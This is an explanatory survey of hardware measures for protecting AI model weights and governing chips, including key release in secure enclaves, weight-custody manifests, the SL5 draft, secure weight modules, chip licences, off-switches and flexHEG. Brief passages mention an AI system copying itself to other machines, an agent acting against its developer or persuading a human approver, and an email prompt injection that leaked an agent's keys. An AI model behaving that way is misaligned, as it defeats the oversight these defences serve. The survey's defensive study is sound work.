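The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but it undermines much of the reason for encrypting the weights, because the company runs the machines that hold the key and the owner must again trust it. According to the white paper, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to be inside the TEE. If the TEE has no permanent storage, the service may have to run without interruption and keep its keys in encrypted memory, which adds engineering work.

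In each case, the right to edit the policy is nearly as valuable as the key, because someone who can add an entry to the list can approve their own machine and have the service release the key to it. The white paper therefore treats a bribed or deceived administrator as a threat to the weights, even if the hardware has no flaws.

Outdated entries on the list put the weights at risk too. If an owner finds a security hole in one version of the loader but leaves that version's measurement on the list, an attacker could run it and use the hole to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs to load the weights, then connecting it automatically or by hand.

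Key release protects only the encrypted copy of the weights. If the developer trained the model on ordinary servers, a readable copy existed there first, and an old backup might still contain it. The developer can destroy those copies after encryption, or train the model inside a TEE so that a readable copy never exists outside one. A thief could also steal the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or for the encryption to become breakable.

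### Getting the weights into the accelerator

The key normally goes to a program on the server's processor, but the accelerator does the arithmetic. The white paper describes two ways to protect the weights as they move from the processor to the accelerator.

In one approach, the accelerator has its own TEE. If the accelerator can attest directly to the key service, the processor only passes along encrypted data that it can't read, and the weights are readable only inside the accelerator's TEE. Otherwise, as with NVIDIA's GPUs, the processor needs a TEE too, and the program inside it also handles readable weights.

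The other approach is for accelerators that have no protection of their own, or whose owners do not use it. The server attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE and blocks all other software from reaching it. The weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that it is "not airtight" and still needs isolation inside the accelerator and a way to turn off the accelerator's debugging tools. This approach could bring older or simpler accelerators into a key-release system, but with a weaker guarantee.

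The white paper reports no implementation of the whole design. It cites separate examples, including an Amazon sample project that protects users' data and an exploratory system on NVIDIA's H100.

### Lending a model to an untrusted customer

Key release is more demanding when the customer runs the hardware. A bank or foreign government may insist on keeping an AI model in its own building, where its staff control the servers and can examine them for as long as they like.

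The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the security start-up Mithril Security gave an early demonstration of this case in November 2023. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an owner who leases a model to a borrower but doesn't trust the borrower with the model's weights. The owner also wants to know how much the borrower uses the model and to be able to turn it off.

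Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, software that ran on an Intel processor with SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program. The borrower's server started with no model on it. It contacted the owner's server and attested, and the owner then sent the whole model over an encrypted connection that ended inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design instead releases only a key after the check.

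The protected program had to get permission from the owner's server before every answer. The owner gave each user a fixed number of queries, and once those ran out the program stopped answering until the owner allowed more. If the owner shut down the server, the program stopped working for everyone. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

AIGovTool showed that an owner could enforce a usage limit and an off-switch on a small model leased to someone else and running on their ordinary processor. The Future of Life Institute said the system was not necessarily ready to deploy, citing its speed and the need for defences against certain hardware attacks. Nobody now maintains BlindAI, the software it is built on. The off-switch also depends on a live connection, so a breakdown at the owner's end would cut off a paying customer just as a deliberate shutdown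 would.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a proposed open standard for the same relationship in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique: "WCM protects the model from the customer." WCM stands for Weight Custody Manifest, a signed file that accompanies the model. It identifies the weights, lists the acceptable measurements of the software that may serve them, and specifies the evidence the hardware must provide.

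The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign the manifest. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the key service must be set up in advance to trust a particular manifest. Valid signatures on a policy that the requesting server supplies would not be enough, because somebody could write and sign a permissive policy for that request. As in the 2025 white paper, the service encrypts the released key so that only the attested program can use it.

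Permission under WCM also expires. The protected program must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it fails, it must stop serving the model and erase its key. Under a one-time release, a server could keep running a model long after its owner had changed the policy. The program needs a reliable clock to know when the permission has lapsed, and the operator has to connect the expiry to the software that answers requests. The specification's sample code can record that the key is gone, but Siddique warns that this record does not prove that a production server has wiped the key from memory.

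OPAQUE's public demonstration tests much less than the full system. One ordinary program on one computer acts as both the key service and the server, using invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the service released the placeholder when the evidence contained an approved measurement and refused when it contained a different one. The 91 accompanying tests also passed, which shows that the decision rules work as written. These tests use made-up certificate authorities and omit the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence, so they don't show whether a chip can keep a key secret.

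According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100, and AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. That is stronger evidence than the public demonstration, though it comes from the company that wrote the standard. Siddique calls the test suite a self-test and no substitute for independent certification.

If the approved serving software has a function for exporting the weights, a server running it will pass every check and still be able to export them. A builder therefore has to examine the software before approving its measurement.

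### What the SL5 Standard asks of accelerators

While these designs start from chips that companies can buy, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, start from the attacker and work out what the chips would need. SL5 is the highest of RAND's security levels. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the standard, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The preliminary version, dated March 2026 and released more widely in May, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including new chip features.

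The draft places the most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves. Each enclave is an isolated network within a single facility, and its machines run only software that the organisation has tested and signed. An enclave's accelerators must protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over their host computer.

Each accelerator needs an identity key from the factory and a separate secure component that stores its keys where the host cannot read them. The accelerator must be able to attest to outsiders, and accelerators that work together must check one another directly, without relying on the host. They must also encrypt everything they send over the links between chips.

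The accelerator must control which parts of its memory the host can see, and the host must have no way to override it. The accelerator must shut the host out before decrypting incoming data and finish encrypting its results before letting the host back in. Otherwise the host could briefly read the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues also require physical protection for the processing cores and memory, where the weights must be readable during computation. A chip might erase its secrets if it detects tampering. Commercial confidential computing does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, so this is one of the largest differences between the draft and current products.

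The accelerator must also accept only firmware that its maker has signed, and must check a signature on every program it runs, including the small programs that perform individual steps of a calculation. Signatures alone may not be enough, because a compromised host could arrange harmless, approved steps into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current accelerators lack a way to prevent it. The firmware could check the order of the steps, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which users do not have to trust the processor. Another option is to combine many steps into a few larger programs and verify those in advance, which would not need the chip maker's help but could make the software harder to build.

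NVIDIA's Blackwell chips meet some of these requirements, but they rely on the processor's TEE to isolate memory and check code. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive by 2028 or 2029. They urge AI companies to approach chip makers while they are designing a new generation, because nobody can add such features to a finished chip.

The draft also has a fallback that doesn't depend on encryption. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Text answers are tiny compared with a large model's weights, so the limit can allow useful work and still make theft very slow. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. The draft doesn't specify the actual limit. According to the draft, the method fails if the outputs that must leave the enclave are not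 much smaller than the model.

### A module that can only run inference

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, go further and propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and perform all of its calculations inside. Outside software could send it a prompt and receive an answer, but could not request the weights or load a general-purpose program. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the module eighth in importance among its priorities, which it drew from more than 20 specialists in industry, government and civil society.

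They argue for a separate device because even the most advanced TEE setups depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers. Its designers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for a general-purpose GPU with billions of transistors.

The device would store the weights in a region of memory that could be written only once. A separate region would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits between the two would let calculations use the weights without copying them into the second region. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip attempted an invalid operation.

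The existing product closest to a secure weight module is the hardware security module, which many organisations use to store cryptographic keys and make signatures without revealing the keys. Hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips, but a secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU in the same kind of enclosure, with its power supply and cooling. Gekker and colleagues suggest that protection should reduce the module's performance by less than 10%.

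The module also depends on unfinished research. Its answers would reveal something about the model, so an attacker who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Tamper-resistant hardware does not prevent this. The module could return less detail with each answer or add random noise. But cryptographers spent decades working out how to make key-storing devices safe to query, and Gekker and colleagues find no equivalent body of work for AI. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

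Several of these documents share contributors, so their agreement that AI companies need stronger hardware should not count as separate endorsements. Pattern Labs, which wrote the 2025 white paper with Anthropic, is now called Irregular, and some of its staff co-wrote the module proposal. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from Irregular's chief technology officer and several Anthropic employees.

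### Progress towards everyday use

Companies can buy or rent the basic parts of key release, which are processors and GPUs that support attestation and key services that check attestation before decrypting. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on confidential computing, chiefly to keep users' data private from the companies themselves. The same hardware can help protect model weights.

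Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to production inference. They still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. A large provider has to manage keys for thousands of machines, update software without invalidating every approval, and diagnose faults without looking inside the protected area. The variety of attestation formats is another obstacle. The Linux Foundation has adopted TRACE, an open specification for attestation evidence supported by AMD, Intel, Microsoft and OPAQUE, but a specification alone does not make different companies' products work together.

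The SL5 rules and the secure weight module are much further from use. The rules are a draft specification that current accelerators only partly meet, and the module is a research programme.

### What approved machines can still run

All of these methods protect particular weights. Key release restricts a model to approved machines, but those machines can still run other models. Suppose a company's server passes attestation, receives the key to a licensed model and runs the model in a virtual machine with eight GPUs. The next day the company can shut down that virtual machine, start another on the same GPUs and load a model from the internet. The new weights are not encrypted, so the server doesn't need a key to run them.

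The key service can deny a model to a machine that fails attestation, but the machine's accelerators still work and can run other models. Under WCM, an owner who revokes permission can stop a customer from using the owner's model, but the customer can load a different one on the same hardware.

Even the approved software may not be tied to one model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the same loader can serve many models and might rarely need to change. Its measurement then identifies the loader but not the weights it loads. The key service has a record of which model's key it released, but not of everything the server runs afterwards.

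The SL5 rule on signed code comes closer to controlling the machine, because an accelerator that follows it would not run an unapproved program. But weights are data, and an approved program for running models could load different weights unless it checked them. The rule also applies only inside Weight Enclaves, where the AI company chooses what to approve, so it helps the company keep control of its own accelerators but gives a government or a rival no power over them.

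Key release still protects well against some threats to AI servers. A dishonest technician who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. Key release can also hinder an AI system that tries to copy itself to other machines, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a form of insider threat. The copy would need a key, and a key service that accepted only approved machines would not release one to any other machine. Stopping a smuggler who runs a freely available model would require a control on the accelerator itself, such as a licence that the chip needs before it will run.

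## Chips that stop working without a current licence

Several researchers have published designs for chips that need a licence to operate. The licence is a short signed message, valid for a limited time or amount of work. Without a current licence, the chip stops or becomes extremely slow, whatever model its owner wants to run.

In the April 2026 survey, Ansari rates hardware off-switches, hardware-enforced licences and flexHEG as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari gives a better rating, "near-term", to licensing that uses the security features of existing commercial chips, but only in a form that a hostile state could probably defeat.

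### Operating licences and offline licensing

CNAS proposed operating licences in January 2024. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a hardened security module that would block the chip unless its firmware and software were up to date. Where the rules called for it, the module would also require a current licence specific to that chip, much as some programs need a product key. The update check would force owners to install fixes for newly discovered security holes. The licence check would let a regulator or manufacturer block a chip by withholding its licence if the buyer had obtained it in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required inspection.

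Current chips have some of the necessary parts, and CNAS expects most of the gaps to take only moderate effort to close. Protecting chips against tampering by their owners is harder, and CNAS estimates that it would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. It suggests introducing the mechanism in stages. First, a firmware update could add a basic licence to chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely. The next step would be packaging that shows signs of tampering. If inspectors visit, this deters owners who want to cheat undetected, but it does little against those who don't care about being caught. Later generations of chips would have to resist tampering outright.

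The scheme also needs a record of who owns each chip. Otherwise the licensing authority might keep renewing the licence of a chip that had changed hands.

In the same month, RAND published a working paper by Kulp and colleagues on a similar mechanism called offline licensing. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can obtain the licence on another machine and load it as a file. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take 100 days. The H100 already has counters for its calculations, memory use and power, and RAND suggested adding logic that caps them at a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against an adversary, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

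RAND's commercial precedent was Intel On Demand, under which Intel sold server processors with some features locked until the customer paid. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* lists SGX, the protected area that Mithril Security used in its demonstration, among the locked features. Customers could pay once or by use. Many objected to paying again for circuits in a processor they had already bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and its latest server processors don't support the scheme. The precedent shows that a manufacturer can ship chips with parts that need a licence, but it is poor evidence that customers will accept them. Intel also locked only extra features, so a missing licence never stopped the whole machine.

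### A licence check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest form of offline licensing that could run on chips already in use. It needs only a firmware update signed by the chip's maker, not new hardware.

Each licence is a small file that specifies the chip it is for, a licence number, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second. A regulator signs the file, and the firmware checks the signature with a built-in public key. Petrie chose to count cycles rather than calculations because the aim is to switch whole chips on or off, and every AI chip can already count cycles.

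When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It checks the signature, confirms that the licence names this chip, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. If all three checks pass, the firmware records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and lets the chip run normally. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no further computation.

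The licence file includes the chip's identity so that one licence can't unlock thousands of chips, and the record of used numbers prevents one licence from unlocking the same chip indefinitely. The record is useful only if the owner can't rewrite it, so the design needs secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. It also needs rollback protection, a permanent counter of the oldest firmware the chip will accept, because the owner could otherwise reinstall a version from before licensing began.

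According to NVIDIA's product documents, the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that it also has suitable memory, but could not find out how much is free, and guesses tens or hundreds of bits. The amount matters because each licence permanently uses up some of it. If 100 bits were free and each licence used one, licences would have to last at least 18 days on average for a chip to work for five years. A chip without suitable memory could instead create a new random request each time it started and wait for the regulator to sign it.

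Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six, with deployment possible within a year. These figures are rough because chip makers don't publish the details of their designs, and the paper doesn't estimate the cost. It compares the licence check with NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, which had to recognise one kind of workload among many. A licence check should be simpler because it treats every workload alike.

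This design's main attraction is that old chips can be updated to use it. O'Gara and colleagues regard retrofits as especially valuable because the stock of chips without any such mechanism grows with every month of delay. But someone has to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to do so, or that it could become a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. These measures work on a company that buys openly, but a smuggler who already has the chips gains nothing by installing the update.

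Petrie also acknowledges weaknesses in chips that do have the update. The design is vulnerable to physical attacks, although these might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The paper does not specify how the chip would halt, so the strength of that step is unknown. If the maker signs a firmware version with a security flaw, owners who have not updated past that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Anyone who obtains the regulator's private key can issue licences, a risk that Petrie would reduce by requiring several regulators to sign. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends licensing through firmware. It predicts that this would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but does not propose it as a replacement for export controls.

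### Thousands of switches that default to off

Petrie's second design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check from the firmware to the security blocks, thousands of small circuits that each need recent permission to keep working.

The chips are off by default because nobody can reliably send them an order to stop. A chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and cut off from the internet. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that any remote off-switch has this weakness, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block an order to stop. Blocking a licence gains the owner nothing, because the chip stops without one. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must keep held down.

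Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random nonce, which the chip sends to the authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for this nonce and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

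That share is small but essential. One block might add numbers, and another might direct data to the left or right. If any such step fails, the whole computation gives wrong results, so the owner can't ignore a stopped block and keep using the rest of the chip.

To defeat Petrie's design, an attacker has to get past most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas the firmware design has only a single check. Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, and Petrie's design tries to shift that burden to the attacker. It is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The paper also discusses the more ambitious goal of resisting a state that has the chips in its possession, without guaranteeing that the design would achieve it.

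Public-key signatures suit this design because the block needs only the public key, which the manufacturer would build permanently into the circuit, so an attacker who scans the chip finds nothing secret. The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each had 1,000 blocks, and every block received two licences a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 trillion nonces. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched one of them would be about 1 in 10²⁶. The paper gives 1 in 10²⁵ because of a multiplication error, but either chance is negligible.

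The blocks would take up little space on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and the rest of the block is small by comparison. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Copies of one circuit share its flaws, so Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. One kind would replace the random nonce with a permanent counter. Another would use a shared secret key, in case quantum computers become able to break public-key signatures. A third would use no cryptography at all. The block and the authoriser would share 10,000 secret bits, and every licence would have to include 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret. A forger would then know around 25 of the 50 bits in a new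 request and have to guess the other 25, which could take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. The last two kinds lose one advantage of the main design, which keeps no secrets on the chip, but they don't depend on that design's assumptions.

No one has built this design. Published circuits support the size estimate, but they don't show that thousands of blocks would work together inside a fast accelerator. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout. Auditors would have to examine that layout to confirm that every route for data and calculation passes through several blocks, because a workload could otherwise avoid them. A faulty block could stop a lawful owner's chip, and only production would show how often that happens. Each licence request would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry operators of isolated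 data centres, who try to let no data out.

Owners can't add these blocks to an existing chip. A leading manufacturer would have to include them in a new generation of chips, which takes years, and those chips would then have to replace the older ones. Petrie estimates the area the blocks would occupy but not what they would cost to design, test or license.

### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence reduces how long a thief can use a stolen chip, but increases the damage if renewal fails. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 accelerators whose licences end on fixed dates, spread evenly through the licence period, and each chip renews only on its last day. A thief takes one chip just after its renewal. Later, a fault stops the licensing service from issuing licences for three days.

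| Length of licence | Longest the stolen chip can run | Lawful chips that stop during the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | All 1,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | About 430 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 100 |
| 90 days | 90 days | About 33 |

With daily licences, a three-day fault in renewing them would shut down the company's whole AI service. Most customers might not notice the same fault if licences lasted 90 days, but a thief could then use a stolen chip for up to three months.

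The sample licence in Petrie's 2024 paper lasts about a week, and the 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications after a failure. In an emergency, nonces and licences could be sent by satellite or carried on a storage device.

Spare licences can also keep a chip running through an interruption, so the firmware design would ideally let it store several. But a thief who takes the chip also gets its spares, and an owner who expects to lose permission can stockpile them. Petrie suggests that the regulator, before issuing more licences, could ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier ones.

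In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its current allowance when the power goes off. Someone who unplugs and steals an accelerator can therefore run it only on spare licences, and the 2025 design doesn't allow for spares, because each block will require a signature on a new nonce. The full length of the licence matters more when the machines keep running, for example when an operator loses its permission or a government seizes a working data centre. A power cut would also disrupt lawful owners, because every chip with embedded off-switches would need a fresh licence before the data centre could resume work.

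The worst failure would be losing the signing keys. If somebody destroyed every copy, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Whoever holds the keys could also stop the chips on purpose, which is why critics call such a mechanism a kill switch.

### Checking the work itself

A licence of this kind applies to the chip rather than to a particular workload. Petrie suggests that later security blocks might accept licences for particular model weights or workloads, but leaves this to future research.

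Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are an attempt to build hardware that can examine the work a chip is doing. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, sets two requirements. First, nobody should be able to bypass the check without ruining the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering. Second, the people who set the rules should be able to change them without changing the hardware, so the check has to run on a general-purpose processor.

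The guarantee processor is a small computer that accompanies one accelerator or a group of them. It would ideally have an open design, so that rival governments could inspect it. It shares a secure enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing fuses on the chip.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour connecting the guarantee processor to the accelerator through an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor can use the interlock to read this traffic, block what the rules forbid, and encrypt the output so that only approved devices can read it. This does not depend on the accelerator being trustworthy, and it requires little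 knowledge of the accelerator's internal design.

For example, guarantee processors could enforce a limit on training. Each processor counts the calculations that went into a result and attaches a signed receipt to it. When the result passes to another accelerator, that accelerator's guarantee processor adds its own count. If the next step would take the total over the limit, the processor blocks it. A licence check would allow the same step as long as the chip's licence was current.

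For inference, Petrie and colleagues describe controlled deployment, in which a model trained on flexHEG devices could leave them only in encrypted form, and only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt it. Those devices could also block the model from running unless safeguards, such as measures against misuse, were in place. This resembles key release, but the hardware enforces the rule, so an AI company could not waive it for its own servers. The hardware could still require licences only for some jobs, such as very large training runs.

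A guarantee processor detects numbers moving but needs a way to determine what they are for, and Petrie and Aarne outline four. It could keep detailed logs for a human auditor, which is simple but exposes the developer's secrets. It could try to classify programs automatically from their code and their use of the chip. The developer could declare each computation in advance for the processor to check. Or the accelerator could accept work only through a restricted set of programming tools designed to make compliance easy to check. The processor could also repeat part of the accelerator's work. To keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

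A chip can't determine whether someone using a model to search software for security holes intends to repair them or exploit them. Developers could also divide a large system into several models, each within the limits, so that no single device could detect the whole system. Petrie and colleagues concluded that fully automatic enforcement, the original hope, is probably out of reach for the first versions. Those versions would still need occasional inspections and a register of who owns the devices.

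### The cost of building flexHEG

An interlock closer to the accelerator's core can monitor more of the work but must handle more data. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes per second with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's, compared with about 3% for traffic between GPUs and about 0.5% for traffic with the rest of the server. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these figures.

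The network card is therefore an attractive place for the interlock. It handles less data, and a company other than the accelerator's maker could replace it. But a model that fits in one server may send little through the card except prompts and answers. To monitor the model's computation, the card would have to read the accelerator's memory directly. Many network cards can do this, although NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked such access by outside devices when Petrie and Aarne wrote.

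The enclosure has to keep people out while letting heat escape. A B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat. Four hardware security modules with tamper-responsive enclosures had the highest US government security rating in early 2025, but their chips run much cooler. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have done little to test such protections on high-performance AI chips. They also warn that a false-alarm rate tolerable for one chip could repeatedly interrupt a cluster of thousands. Putting many accelerators in one enclosure would make it easier to design, but if a part broke, operators would have to open the enclosure or work without the affected accelerator.

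A FlexHEG guarantee processor might also block its chip unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months, to keep the rules current. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip that missed an update could fall back on a permanent set of baseline rules. These might allow any work on a small group of chips, or inference with particular models that authorities had signed as safe. If the authorities signed the most popular models, most inference servers could run without an operating licence, and a missed renewal would not interrupt them. However, nobody could reliably force owners to replace the baseline rules. A loophole in them would stay open, and a model that seemed safe when it was signed might later prove dangerous.

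Early prototypes have tested parts of the idea. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet the security requirements, and were unsure how secure a finished version could be. By 2025 there was also a prototype that took detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use.

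Petrie and Aarne aimed for a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. By their own estimates, that would be difficult for a version built into the accelerator. Manufacturers might take one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and older chips would remain useful for frontier development for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin. Replacing network cards or updating firmware would be faster but less secure, and a firmware update would also need the cooperation of the component's manufacturer.

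No reliable figure exists for the cost of a finished device. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1–2% rise in costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leadership. Ansari finds that no published work has settled how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor.

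*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEG as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel, to reduce risk sooner and prepare for stronger controls. Ansari likewise suggests two approaches: adapting the counters on existing chips for domestic rules, where the companies involved are likely to cooperate, and developing guarantee processors in sealed enclosures for agreements between states.

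## Requiring a person to approve the start of a session

A key service can check an attestation report and release a model's key without human involvement, and a regulator's computer could sign chip licences the same way. Both systems follow rules that people wrote earlier, so neither a released key nor a signed licence shows that a person approved the job about to start.

Hardware multi-factor authentication would add that evidence. Multi-factor authentication usually means proving your identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a physical device. For an inference server, the hardware would enforce a rule that a session starts only after a person approves it with something beyond a software credential. No published design for inference servers appears to use this name. The most similar work covers logging in, access to model weights, licences for large numbers of chips, and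 AI agents that use signing keys.

### What approval adds to attestation

An attacker who steals the password that a cloud company's scheduling software uses to start jobs could use it to start a licensed model on an approved server. The chips are genuine and every measurement matches, so the key service would release the key. Attestation would have worked correctly, because it only identifies the machine and its software. If the session also needed a signature from a device that an engineer carries, the stolen password would not be enough.

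Approval can't replace attestation, though. The engineer can't see whether someone has altered the server's firmware, so they could approve a session on a compromised machine in good faith.

A software credential is weaker evidence that a person wanted something done when an AI agent can use it. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, a study from Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) report that instructions hidden in an email caused OpenClaw, a widely used program for running agents, to lose private keys in under five minutes in early 2026. OpenClaw's security policy describes the agent as "not a trusted principal".

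An agent might also act against its developer without any outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures specific to this threat for later versions of the SL5 Standard. Such an agent could use any password it found, but it could not press a button on a device in someone's hand. It could still try to persuade that person to press it.

### Physical credentials and named approvers

The simplest physical credential is a hardware token that produces one-time passwords. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) explains how it works. The organisation that issues the token stores a secret on it and registers the same secret with the system the user logs in to. The user operates the token to calculate a short-lived password from the secret, and the system checks the password. The secret stays off the user's computer and phone, so malicious software on them can't copy it.

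The user must have the token at hand and operate it every time. People forget their tokens, and using one interrupts their work. An AI service that restarts servers at any hour would always need somebody with a token on duty. A one-time password also shows only that somebody used the token, not which model or server that person meant to approve.

With a passkey, the user's phone or security key holds a private key and signs a fresh challenge, while the service stores only the matching public key. *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) is the closest work to session approval because it uses passkeys to put a person in charge of an AI agent's permissions. A named person must approve every credential the agent receives and every high-risk action it takes, and may do so on a different device from the one running the agent.

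The agent's own keys can't leave secure hardware, and the model never receives a credential it could use to create further access. Each permission covers particular services, actions and resources for a limited time. An agent that delegates work can pass on a narrower permission but not a wider one. When an agent runs in the cloud, each key lasts a single task.

That is close to approving a session, but the permission governs what an agent may do at other companies' services, and the server that runs the agent can start without it. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among their security priorities, one place above confidential computing. One co-author of that ranking disclosed that they had co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for agents.

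### Two people for access to model weights

AI companies already require more than one person's approval for some sensitive operations. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. These controls are part of the third of the company's AI safety levels and mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. The accompanying report lists two-party authorisation alongside limits on outgoing data and formal procedures for changing Anthropic's systems.

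This rule prevents a dishonest employee acting alone, or an intruder who has taken over one employee's account, from reaching the weights. However, it protects only the weights file, which an employee may not need to handle when starting a model on an approved server.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft adopts a broader control, called dual authorisation, from the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this control, certain commands run only after two authorised people approve them. Each organisation chooses the commands, with emphasis on those that involve its most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. An organisation could include starting a session, but the draft does not specifically require it. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting.

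The draft allows two ways of enforcing the rule. In an authorisation workflow, software holds the command until both people have approved it. With split knowledge, each person has part of a cryptographic secret, and neither part works alone. An administrator who can change the workflow software might be able to remove the second approval, but would not get the missing part of a secret that way.

Physical access follows a similar rule. Only custodians may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

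NIST warns that the two approvers might collude, and suggests rotating the duty among staff. It also warns against requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting employees against a capable foreign intelligence service. They list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough at this level, or whether governments would have to help.

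### Signatures from several bodies

Other proposals require several institutions to approve the operation of chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described one in the essay *d/acc* (2025). Buterin prefers to regulate AI through legal liability, and proposes the chip controls in case liability is not enough. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

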